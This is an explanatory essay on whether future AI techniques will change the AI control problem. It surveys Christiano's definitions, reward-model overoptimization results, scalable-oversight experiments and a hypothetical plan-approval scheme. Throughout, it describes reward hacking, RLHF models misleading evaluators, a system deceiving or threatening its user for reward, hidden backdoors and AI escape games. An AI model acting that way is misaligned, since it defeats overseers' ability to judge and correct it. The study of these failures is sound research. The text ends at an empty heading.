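# Will future AI techniques change the control problem, and what would a precise argument for that have to show?

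## The question and where it comes from

The control problem is how to get AI systems to do what people want as competently as they could do anything else. Researchers have methods for parts of this problem that work on today's systems, such as training a model on human judgements of its answers or reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. An old objection is that this work will not last, because the most powerful AI will rely on techniques or abilities that nobody has yet described.

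Suppose a laboratory trains its models to turn down dangerous requests. Human raters mark the answers, training reinforces the ones they liked, and the models behave fairly well. A critic then tells the laboratory that the next kind of AI will make this method worthless. The critic could easily be right, but the laboratory can do very little with the warning, because it doesn't know which feature of the new systems would make the raters' marks ineffective, or whether the repair would take a month or mean starting again. Pointing out that AI techniques keep changing doesn't help either, since many changes, such as a cheaper chip or a tidier way of adjusting a network, might leave the method working as before. The critic has to connect a particular change in AI to the failure of this method.

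### The control problem as a gap

The definition comes from Paul Christiano, who finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021). He gave it in 2015 on a blog about AI control, which Arbital reproduces. In *Scalable AI control*, he compares how effectively AI systems can advance what we value with how effectively they can advance anything else. If they are worse at advancing what we value, the difference is a gap that he wants to make as small as possible.

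*The steering problem*, another of his posts on Arbital, illustrates the gap with a capable AI that is asked to run an academic conference. Nobody can write down everything that makes a conference good. A system that imitates successful organisers will never do better than they do. A system that maximises the organisers' reported satisfaction will produce whatever scores well on the questionnaire, which may be a rather superficial conference. Yet the same abilities could probably run a company that maximises its own growth, because growth is easy to measure. If machines can fully serve growth but only partly serve the purposes of a conference, that difference is the control problem.

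A system that is bad at everything therefore has no control problem in this sense, and Christiano thought in 2015 that no gap had yet appeared. He also saw that his wording had a flaw, because some values may be harder to realise than others, whoever pursues them, and then a gap would remain even if people could direct their machines perfectly. To fix this, he proposed measuring performance on subgoals that nearly all values share, such as gaining resources or staying secure. He thought these subgoals mattered most anyway, since he expected catastrophes to come mainly from AI systems that fail to pursue them on our behalf.

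The definition also ties the problem to a kind of AI. Christiano (2017), in *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides with the same title as the post, starts from a "benchmark" system built from whatever ingredients work at the time. The task is to build a counterpart that does what its users want, is nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and stays so as the ingredients improve. Christiano adds in a note on the slide that each possible AI poses a different problem. So the critic is right in one sense, because a new kind of AI brings a new control problem by definition. But the laboratory can accept this and still not know how much of its present method it could carry over, which is what it needs to know.

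"AI control" later also took on the narrower meaning of making sure that models could not cause serious trouble even if they tried their hardest (Filan 2024, *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*).

### How present systems learn

Most of the methods at issue apply to systems that learn from feedback. In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the system until its outputs match. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control* groups the two together because in both, outside feedback defines the objective that the system optimises.

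That shared feature causes much of the worry. Christiano considers a program that learns to reproduce human labels marking which scenes contain people. He expects a more sophisticated program to converge on the labels, including the labellers' errors, even if it has all the information it would need to do better. The harm is small for labels like "contains a person", but it might not be for labels like "good plan".

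A language model is a large neural network that learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. The text itself supplies the right answers, so no human labels are needed. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to be helpful, so laboratories train it further to make it helpful. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare or score the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their scores, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets out the general idea, which is to learn a reward function from the user's feedback and then optimise it. The paper also describes any solution that fails to keep up with more capable agents as a stopgap.

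Many current language models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. Reading the chain of thought is a control technique, because overseers can search it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. This works only to the extent that the written steps reflect the computation that produces the answer.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. There is no precise test for AGI that everyone accepts, and people disagree about when it will arrive partly because they disagree about what the term means.

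### The dispute over foreseeable techniques

When Christiano introduced *The steering problem*, he called it "very improbable" that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could yield human-level AI. So at the time he defined the problem without reference to any particular technique. It assumes that we already have black boxes with human-level abilities, and that we know what each box does but nothing about how it works. For example, one box might answer any yes-or-no question at least as well as a given person would. The problem is to use such boxes to write a program that is as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities.

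This approach avoids only part of the critic's objection. Christiano suspected that the rest of the safety problem, including unwanted goals that arise while engineers build the boxes, depends more closely on the techniques they use. He also considered a similar objection, that real abilities will be messier than clean boxes, so there is no reason to expect solutions for the boxes to be useful. He conceded that many solutions would not apply and that all would be incomplete, but he thought it a larger leap to conclude that the ideas behind them would be irrelevant. His reply doesn't establish that the ideas will carry over. It does show that the objector needs more than a difference between real abilities and the boxes to conclude that the ideas will be useless.

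By the posts of 2015 and 2016, he had come to favour working on techniques that researchers already had or could foresee. Arbital's *A possible stance for AI control research* describes a spectrum from the control problem for foreseeable techniques in the near future to the problem for unknown techniques in the further future. An unknown technique here is a way of building AI that nobody can yet describe. Foreseeable developments include faster computers and better optimisation. Arbital's *Research directions in AI control* states the resulting policy of working on existing techniques and speculating as little as possible about later ones.

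Christiano accepted much of the critic's premise. He was not predicting that techniques would stay the same, and he thought the control problem was unlikely to become relevant soon or to concern systems built only from the techniques that looked most promising in his day. But he doubted that anyone could do better by guessing at the alternative, because work aimed at future systems makes its own assumptions, and those looked at least as shaky. In Arbital's *The state of the steering problem*, he made the stronger claim that a solution that works for a reinforcement learner or a supervised learner would imply a solution under essentially any other reasonable assumptions. If that were true, most of the critic's case would fail. But he gave the claim as a summary of his view, without proof, and it depends heavily on which assumptions count as reasonable.

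Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mainly on the theory of highly capable AI, were on the other side. The hope behind this kind of work, as Christiano put it when he laid out the case for it, is that some difficulties are "timeless", meaning that they arise for a wide range of possible designs and that understanding them would stay useful when techniques change. As he understood MIRI's programme, a main concern was stable self-improvement, the question of how to build an agent that pursues a goal, is willing to rewrite itself, and very probably still pursues the same goal afterwards. This question can be stated without reference to neural networks or rewards, so an answer might survive a change of technique. Christiano was unconvinced because, as Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* explains, he expected a human-level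 reasoner to handle the matter as an ordinary case of judgement under uncertainty.

Views on this differed within MIRI. Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk about MIRI's machine-learning agenda, lists among its working assumptions that future AI systems will probably resemble more powerful versions of present ones. So the two camps were divided partly by research programme, and one organisation could include both.

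Many machine-learning researchers of the time held a third position, which people tend to forget. They expected techniques to change and thought the change would make control easier. The post on unsupervised learning quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who had written the year before that everyone in the field agreed the future lay in unsupervised learning, which means learning without labels or rewards from people. Christiano found that AI researchers often expected such systems to pick up human concepts from the world, so that users could give instructions in ordinary language and the machine would understand and carry them out. He thought this hypothesis was reasonable but declined to rely on it. He reported that most MIRI researchers thought unsupervised learning would not solve the problem by default. He also had the impression, which he marked as unconfirmed, that most of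 them thought humanity was probably doomed if it remained stuck with the reinforcement learning then available.

In 2015, the claim that future techniques will change the control problem had at least two meanings, one of them hopeful. Anyone who makes the claim has to say whether the change would make control easier or harder. The critic in the laboratory means that future techniques will make existing work useless, which might happen either because control becomes harder or because it becomes so easy that nobody needs the work.

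In late 2016 Christiano introduced the term "prosaic AGI" for human-level AI built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records that he expected aligning it with human wishes to be easier than MIRI did. Christiano and MIRI therefore disagreed both about whether to study known techniques and about how hard the problem is for them, and evidence on one of these questions doesn't settle the other.

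Language models have since made the choice less abstract. They come from deep learning, the route Christiano had called very improbable, and laboratories train them with the kind of feedback he proposed to study. In 2026 researchers still disagree about whether language models will lead to the most powerful systems. Some expect more computing power and training to be enough. Others expect those systems to rest on a different design, in which language models are only one component or play no part. If the first group is right, much of the work on present control techniques is relevant to the most powerful systems. If the second is right, one of the critic's premises is true, but the critic still has to establish the rest of the argument.

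### Two forms of the claim

Two different events could make the laboratory's method fail, and people often confuse them. The first is a change in how AI is built. If someone discovers a technique that produces systems that do not learn from raters' marks or do not write down their reasoning, the method will lack the marks or written reasoning it relies on. This could happen even if the new systems are no more capable than today's.

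The second is a change in what AI can do. Systems are still designed in the old way, but they pass some level of ability at which the method of controlling them stops working. The argument that this will happen is the threshold argument. An example from the Arbital post on scalable control shows part of its appeal. A user holds a button that rewards a learning system for each task done well, which works while the user can judge the results. But a world-class party planner would learn to produce plans that look good to the user, which may differ from plans for a good party, and a still more capable system might find that it can deceive or threaten the user into pressing the button. Control weakens gradually in this example, while a threshold argument has to make the stronger claim that the method fails past a certain level.

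Some MIRI work raised the same kind of concern in general terms. Taylor (2016) considers a solution unsatisfactory in the long run if it depends on a system not knowing some discoverable fact or being unable to think of a certain strategy. *what misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, from the forum LessWrong, suggests that such a fact could be about the system's own situation, for instance that it is in training. The discussion there includes the claim that researchers probably could not study high levels of this situational awareness in the systems of the time. If so, a method might pass every test on weaker systems and still depend on their not understanding their situation.

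The two forms need different evidence. Someone who expects unknown techniques to change the problem has to explain why designs that nobody can describe would undo methods made for the present ones. Someone who expects a threshold can describe the dangerous ability today, and researchers can look for early signs of it in existing models, but the argument must still explain why control would fail at that level when it held just below it. A new technique may arrive together with a jump in ability, which makes it hard to tell which of them broke the method. If a system built in the old way with the same new ability would also have broken it, the ability alone was enough.

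## When a control technique scales

A control technique is scalable if it keeps working as AI improves, with little further work, but the term means very little unless we specify the kind of improvement. Christiano insists on this because he doesn't think AI improves along a single scale of capability. For example, a model trained on raters' marks might become much better at programming but no better at guessing what a particular rater likes to read. Raters who could no longer follow its code would struggle to mark it, while those who mark its letters and recipes could carry on as before.

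### Kinds of progress and amounts of work

Christiano starts with progress that is easy to foresee, such as faster computers, better optimisation and richer models. He then adds techniques that exist but are currently impractical, and then concrete future capabilities, which a researcher can describe without knowing how anyone will build them. Finally, he considers developments that nobody has anticipated, which a control technique can handle only if it assumes very little about the AI systems.

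The researcher has less to go on at each step, and Christiano thought the foreseeable kinds of progress were hard enough to start with. The critic's warning is about the last step, where AI uses techniques that are still unknown. Even if the warning is correct, a control technique could still handle every earlier kind of progress, which would be very useful if AI spends another ten years on those. If a control technique already fails under better optimisation, the critic can make the argument without unknown techniques.

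Technique T scales to development D if, after D, the control gap under T stays small and so does the adaptation work, which is the effort needed to make T work on the new systems. Both conditions are necessary. If effort were unlimited, every technique would scale, because a laboratory could replace T with something else and call it an update. And if only the effort counted, a laboratory could leave T unchanged and say that it had scaled, however badly it worked.

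Christiano counts the work of adapting a technique as small if, for example, it makes future systems 1% harder to deploy or takes a constant amount of work for each new problem. The work is large if it depends on insights that nobody has had yet, if nobody can say how much of it there will be, or if it takes up a big share of all AI research. Suppose that building one generation of systems takes 1,000 researcher-years and the next takes 10,000. A technique that adds 1% takes 10 researcher-years and then 100, so its share stays the same. One that takes a constant 50 researcher-years falls from 5% of the total to 0.5%. If adaptation takes 30% of the total, the work grows from 300 researcher-years to 3,000, and the laboratory has a strong reason to ship without it. Christiano argues similarly in his 2017 slides that developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment if researchers can't produce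 aligned versions of the AI systems that actually work. This comparison leaves out techniques that depend on an unknown insight, because nobody can estimate how much work they would take.

There is a grey area between 1% and 30%. Christiano admits that his definition isn't completely precise, though he thinks it is often clear in practice which proposals scale.

### The button and the driver

In the earlier example, a user rewards a learning system by pressing a button. This technique assumes that the user can tell good work from bad and that the system can get the button pressed only by doing the work.

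Both assumptions hold while the user knows more about parties than the system does. The first fails for a world-class party planner, because the user can only reward what looks good. The second fails if the system can deceive or threaten the user. The system's performance on other aims doesn't suffer in the same way. Christiano points out that if its income depended on planning parties, it would apply its full abilities to the most profitable party. It would also get better at protecting its hardware, which it needs to keep receiving reward. So the gap between how well the system serves the user and how well it achieves other aims grows with its abilities.

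Different developments would make the two assumptions fail. A system could easily become a better planner without learning to influence people, or the reverse. They also need different fixes, since an expert judge might solve the first problem but would do little about a system that can frighten the expert.

Christiano's other example is a car that learns by imitation. An expert drives, the car records the sensor readings and the expert's actions, and a model learns to predict the actions from the readings. The car does whatever the model predicts the expert would do. Suppose this gives acceptable driving. A human who expects the car in front to brake still takes a few hundred milliseconds to respond to its brake lights, so a faithful imitation includes the same delay. At 30 metres per second, the car travels nine metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. A better learning algorithm doesn't help,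 because it will only predict the delay more accurately.

The example involves no deception or bad behaviour, and the car may be as safe as the expert. Imitation fails to scale because the same learning methods could produce a much better driver if engineers specified the goal (avoid crashes, ride smoothly, arrive quickly) and let the system work out how to achieve it. The imitator can't improve, so it falls behind as this alternative gets better. A technique like this can pass every safety test and still stop providing control because people no longer use it.

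### The limit test

Both failures come from assumptions that are true of weak systems and that nobody had reason to state. Christiano describes a way to find such assumptions early. Because it is easy to picture systems that optimise their feedback more and more effectively, the researcher imagines the limit, a system that outputs whatever maximises the feedback signal, and checks whether the technique would still work. Christiano credits this approach to MIRI, which uses a slightly different version for any precisely defined objective.

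With the reward button, the limiting system does whatever gets the button pressed, and both assumptions fail. The limiting version of the car predicts the expert perfectly. It is harmless but still brakes late, so the assumption that human driving is good enough fails. In RLHF, the signal is the score from a reward model, the second model that learned to predict the raters' marks, so the limiting system searches all possible answers for the one with the highest predicted score. Nearly all of those answers are unlike anything the raters marked, so the technique relies on the reward model being right about them. It also relies on the raters being right.

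The test assumes that reinforcement learning, broadly defined, will remain dominant, which Christiano called plausible but unlikely, and that nobody will get better at designing rewards, which he called implausible. These assumptions aren't his forecast; he guessed that doing nothing about control would be enough for the progress that actually occurs. He compared himself to an engineer working on the safety features of next year's car, who can't assume the finished car will include all sensible precautions, because choosing them is the engineer's job.

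A more serious problem with the limit test is that no real system reaches the limit. A technique that fails there might fail next year, or it might work for every system anyone ever builds. The laboratory can use the test to identify which assumption to worry about, but it needs measurements to find out how far away the failure is.

### More optimisation against a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known measurement of this kind, on models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs they wanted, so they used a large reward model instead and defined its score, the "gold score", as the true one. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the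 gold score changed. They did this with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which n answers are drawn and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

One of their test questions is the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the proxy selected "A sponge". With n = 100, it selected a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Results for single questions are noisy, and at n = 30,000 the proxy selected an answer about potholes with a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls as n grows.

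To describe the curve, they measure how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the distribution of answers hasn't changed, and d stands for its square root. For best-of-n sampling the gold score is

R = d(α − βd).

The constant α gives the initial benefit from optimising, and β gives the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. The gold score peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β.

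For illustration, let α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per question. It is already 1.20 with 150 samples, and it falls back to 1.20 by 22,000, although the proxy score keeps rising. At d = 5 the formula gives a gold score of zero, so the answers would be no better than at the start. The formula has some predictive power, since Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

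"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tested a larger language model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the larger model did not seem to exploit the proxy sooner. This is weak evidence because the paper compared only two sizes, but it illustrates why "more capable" is too vague. In this setting, the technique worked about as well with a richer model but failed under more optimisation, and Christiano lists both richer models and more optimisation as foreseeable progress.

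The laboratory can push the peak outwards with a larger reward model or fresh labels. A larger reward model lowers β, and halving β in the example doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is R = d(α − β log d), and Gao and colleagues calculate what happens if developers split the training into k rounds and collect fresh labels to train a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score at distance d rises by βd log k. It follows that the peak is k times as far out and k times as high. On these assumptions, the number of labels grows in proportion to the peak's height, which seems affordable. But Gao and colleagues didn't run this experiment, and they expect the relation to fail beyond some number of rounds.

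*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a recent follow-up, is less encouraging. In its mathematical model, true improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Developers should therefore raise K in step with log M, because raising it faster risks over-optimisation and raising it more slowly leaves improvement unused. Ignoring constants, doubling K means squaring M, so a laboratory with 10,000 comparisons would need 100 million.

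Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but under both forms the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the improvement. By Christiano's measures, that is neither a constant amount of work nor a 1% overhead. The result doesn't contradict the calculation by Gao and colleagues, because it covers comparisons that developers choose in advance. Aouad and colleagues leave collecting comparisons adaptively to future work. Whether RLHF scales to stronger optimisation may depend heavily on whether fresh labels are as useful as the simple algebra suggests.

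Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits those methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

These results concern only the reward model's errors about its labels. In the synthetic experiments the labeller is right by definition, so the experiments can't detect the party planner's problem, where the labeller is wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

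*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests part of this with human evaluators. On a question-answering task, they accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers as correct before RLHF and 65.1% after. On programming tasks, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Models trained on a better reward misled people far less often, so the increase came from optimising a flawed reward and wasn't an inevitable result of making the model stronger.

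Developers can also replace the rater with an AI verifier that checks each answer against a written list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this against a panel of three frontier models. Stronger verifiers greatly reduced exploitation of the verifier but didn't end it. Where the list left out important kinds of failure, judges who used the list preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed the answers as a whole preferred the model from before training. A better verifier can't fix an incomplete list, so developers still have to find out what is missing.

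*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI-written safety research. If training on human feedback rewards research that appears correct to reviewers, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Nobody has measured this effect, but the argument gives laboratories a reason to be careful about handing their adaptation work to the same systems that the work is for.

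### Judges who are weaker than the system

Optimising a system to please human judges can make their evaluations less reliable, and so can a widening gap in ability between the judges and the system. A system may be far more able than its judges even if nobody trained it to please them. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger systems.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the ability gap. They set up four games between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the correct side after two models argue. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional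 company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

Every model received a rating as Guard and another as Houdini in each game, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If G and H are the two ratings, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals Houdini's, and 1 chance in 11 when Houdini is 400 points ahead. "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measures each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then fits lines that relate general ability to skill in each game.

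Greater ability had different effects in each game. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Mafia, both sides improved with ability, but the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard because more capable models more often produced a backdoor that worked. The working backdoors were no harder to spot.

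From these lines Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of overseeing a system 400 points above the first Guard. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which each system that passes oversight becomes the Guard for the next one up. Every step has to succeed, so three steps at 80% each would give only 51% overall. With the best number of steps, the results were:

| Game | Calculated success at a 400-point gap |
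|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who tosses a coin gets 50% in Debate, so the figure for that game is less impressive than it looks beside the others. All four figures are extrapolations to a 400-point gap, because the models' general ratings ranged only from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points. The Houdinis were ordinary models prompted to be deceptive, and they are now well behind the frontier. The Wargames result is probably weak evidence about the effect of the gap itself, because the Houdini's skill in that game hardly varied with general ability. The first Guard would presumably have done about as badly against a Houdini at its own level. The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. I think the slopes matter more, since they depend on the task and on which side gains more from extra ability.

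Later work supports the emphasis on the task. *FormalJudge* (2026) paired four sizes of judge with four sizes of agent from one model family and asked the judges to detect deception. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents grew larger, and asking them to reason step by step didn't reliably help. Detection worked much better when the judge model only extracted simple facts from the record of the agent's actions and a conventional logic solver drew the conclusion. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter judge did far better on 72-billion-parameter agents than the best ordinary judge. The method needs tasks where simple facts settle the matter, which rules out much of what people want from AI.

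Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. In their version, a strong model proposes an answer to a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the proposer. Debate helped in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally, and had no effect in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a laboratory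 could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence on human judges. Across its experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing the cases. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser, the paper's stand-in for ordinary human feedback, left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance.

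The human result is encouraging but easy to overinterpret. Judges chose between two options for each claim, so guessing gives 50%, and about half of the rise only brought them up to that level. The group with a single adviser started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve. The adviser also had to defend its assigned answer, true or false, a design that Elasky and colleagues avoided because it can make consultancy look artificially weak.

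These debaters were also not trained to win over the judges, so the experiment varies the ability gap but leaves out optimisation pressure. Carro and colleagues cite two studies that include it. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found less exploitation with debate training than with standard training on AI feedback. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using such oversight methods in production. How much adaptation debate would need at production scale is therefore still unknown, which counts against it by Christiano's measures.

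## What counts as a change, and what an argument for it must show

A control technique can fail without the control problem changing in any interesting way. If a laboratory's reward model goes out of date and fresh labels fix it, the laboratory has lost some time and money, but the control problem is the same. Christiano thought that most lines of AI research could advance for years and leave the control problem basically the same, but he gave no rule for telling when its nature has changed.

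### Grades of change

The field has no agreed scale for changes to the control problem. The five grades below are a working proposal that builds on Christiano's distinction between adaptation that takes few resources and adaptation that takes many, and others might reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

| Grade | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reapplication | The laboratory runs the same procedure on the new system | Raters mark the new model's answers and training continues as before |
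| Cheap repair | An assumption fails, but a known fix restores it at small cost | Users can't judge party plans any more, so the laboratory hires a professional planner to judge them |
| New ideas | An assumption fails and nobody knows how to restore or replace it | The system can fool every judge the laboratory could hire |
| New object or evidence | People have to control something different, or lose sight of what they used to observe | The laboratory used to control one model and now has to control thousands that trade with one another |
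| Disappearance | The gap stays closed without any work on control | Systems do what people want as soon as they can do anything useful |

If present methods can be reapplied or easily repaired, the nature of the problem hasn't changed. When a failure calls for new ideas, the laboratory faces the same question but no longer has an answer to it. Whether that counts as a change in the problem's nature depends partly on how the terms are defined. Such a failure would be enough to support the critic, who claims only that present methods will stop being useful.

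A new object to control, or new evidence, changes the problem more, because even a good new idea may then address the wrong problem. For example, each of thousands of trading models could satisfy its raters while the market as a whole does something nobody wants.

The scale should include the control problem disappearing, because that would also make present work unnecessary. Christiano based his guess that doing nothing would be enough on this possibility. He expected people to be good at building AI that does what they want by the time they were good at building AI that does anything. He still worked on control, to make worse outcomes less likely and less severe.

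The grade depends on the technique and the date as well as the development. A failure that needs a new idea today may be easy to repair once someone has had that idea. So anyone who claims that the nature of the problem will change should also say for which techniques and by when.

### Changes that matter less than they seem to

A new architecture, meaning a new way of arranging a network's computation, matters if it removes something a control technique uses, such as written reasoning. Training on raters' marks needs answers that people can mark and a system that training can adjust, and a network with a different design might still meet both needs. Christiano argued in 2016 that existing proposals depended only weakly on details such as architecture and optimisation methods.

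Fast progress leaves less time for repairs, so a good repair can arrive too late. It doesn't by itself make any assumption false.

Distribution shift occurs when a system receives inputs unlike its training data. A model trained on grades for letters written in English may write poor letters in Portuguese. The laboratory can have Portuguese speakers grade those letters and then retrain the model, which is reapplication. The shift is more serious if nobody can grade the new answers, as might be true of proofs in a branch of mathematics that no person has learned.

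### The test

Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* defends arguing in advance that certain problems will be hard. Its main reason is a version of the threshold argument, in which an AI behaves well only up to some level of ability. In some of these cases the AI has no bad intention before it reaches that level, so even a full view of its earlier thinking would not reveal the problem, and people who relied only on observation would find out too late.

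A comment under the page suggests that people often object more to the particular problems than to the method. For example, the commenter complains that nobody has clearly described a capability state in which our poor understanding of self-referential reasoning leads to catastrophe. A capability state describes what a future system can do, but not how people will build it. The commenter says a clear description would be an argument that the problem may be critical and would also help determine what the problem is.

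Suppose a critic describes a system that can work out from a rater's past marks what that rater likes to hear. The laboratory can see why this is serious, since the marks might end up measuring flattery, and where to start, perhaps by hiding the raters' identities from the system. It could learn neither from a warning that future AI will be very different.

The comment asks only for the capability state. To show that a development will undo a control technique, the critic has to do rather more:

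1. Name the technique and what it promises.
2. List the assumptions that the promise depends on.
3. Describe the capability state.
4. Show that an assumption is false in that state, and that the promise fails as a result.
5. Show that the repair is costly.
6. Show that the state is likely, and that it will arrive before the repair does.

The promise needs to be specific, because it's unclear what would count as breaking a promise like "keeps the model safe". Listing the assumptions is often the hardest part, since people leave out whatever they take for granted. Taylor gives two useful places to look for them: facts the system could discover but hasn't, and strategies it hasn't thought of.

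A promise can still hold when one of its assumptions is false. For example, a laboratory may assume that its raters read every answer to the end. If they only skim, their ratings are still usable as long as bad answers are usually bad from the first line.

Few critics could establish all of this with certainty. Suppose a critic is 80% sure of each of four claims, given that the earlier ones are true: the capability state will arrive before a repair could be ready, an assumption will be false, the promise will fail, and the repair will require substantial resources. The probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. This falls well short of showing that present work will be useless, but a 41% chance of losing its main control technique is reason enough for a laboratory to start on a replacement. These probabilities are hard to estimate unless the critic specifies a capability state.

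Even if a critic fails the test, the technique may not last, because a development that nobody has thought of could break it.

### An invented case: people approve every plan

Some techniques may work now but become less dependable as AI improves. Arbital's example is having users understand an agent's behaviour and give reliable feedback on it afterwards. In a stricter version, a company's AI agents buy parts, book freight and pay suppliers, but a person has to approve each agent's written plan before the agent acts. The company promises that no plan goes ahead unless a person has read it and judged it harmless.

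This assumes that the staff have time to read every plan and can recognise a harmful one. It also assumes that the agents do what their plans say and can't act without approval.

At first the agents write 1,800 plans a day. Reading a plan takes six minutes and each reviewer reads for six hours a day, so 30 reviewers can read them all. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful and the reviewers catch 95% of those. Then one harmful plan gets through about every 111 days.

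In another capability state, agents are no cleverer and no less honest but much cheaper, and the company runs a thousand times as many. They write 1.8 million plans a day, which would take 30,000 people to review. At $50 an hour, each review costs $5. If an agent can write a plan for ten cents, review makes up 98% of the cost of an approved plan. The company could keep its promise by limiting the agents to 1,800 plans a day, but it would get far less work from them than a competitor that skipped the review.

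The obvious fix is to have an AI reviewer read every plan and send suspicious ones to the 30 people. Suppose it flags 95% of the harmful plans and 0.05% of the harmless ones. It would then send the staff 171 of the day's 180 harmful plans and about 900 harmless ones. The staff can read all 1,071 and still have time for another 729. This depends on false alarms being rare. If the AI reviewer flagged 1% of the harmless plans, it would send about 18,000 of them a day, ten times as many plans as the staff can read.

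Even if the staff catch every harmful plan they see, nine a day still get through. That is the same share of all plans as before, but a thousand times as many accidents. Delegation is an easy fix if the company only wanted a low error rate, but to keep accidents as rare as they were, the AI reviewer has to catch 99.995% of harmful plans.

The company also has to know that the AI reviewer is this good. If the staff spend their spare time checking random plans that the AI reviewer passed, then at the 95% catch rate they will find a harmful one about every 274 days. They could learn faster by planting harmful plans of their own. But the AI reviewer would have to catch about 60,000 of these in a row before the company could be 95% confident that it catches 99.995%, and the planted plans would cover only the kinds of harm that the staff can think of. The repair also adds the assumption that the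 AI reviewer doesn't share the agents' blind spots, which might be false if both come from the same model.

Timing also matters, even when the failed assumption and the repair are the same. Suppose the AI reviewer takes a year to build. If the number of plans doubles every six months, there will be four times as many by then, and 120 reviewers can handle them. If it doubles every month, the company will reach 1.8 million plans a day after about ten months, two months before the AI reviewer is ready.

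So a larger volume of plans isn't enough to show that approval needs new ideas, although an AI reviewer that catches 99.995% might need some. A change in the agents' capabilities would be worse if it let them write plans whose harm no person could recognise, because sending those plans to people wouldn't help. The company would need a method such as debate, which has had mixed results with weaker judges.

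### Defeaters and the burden of proof

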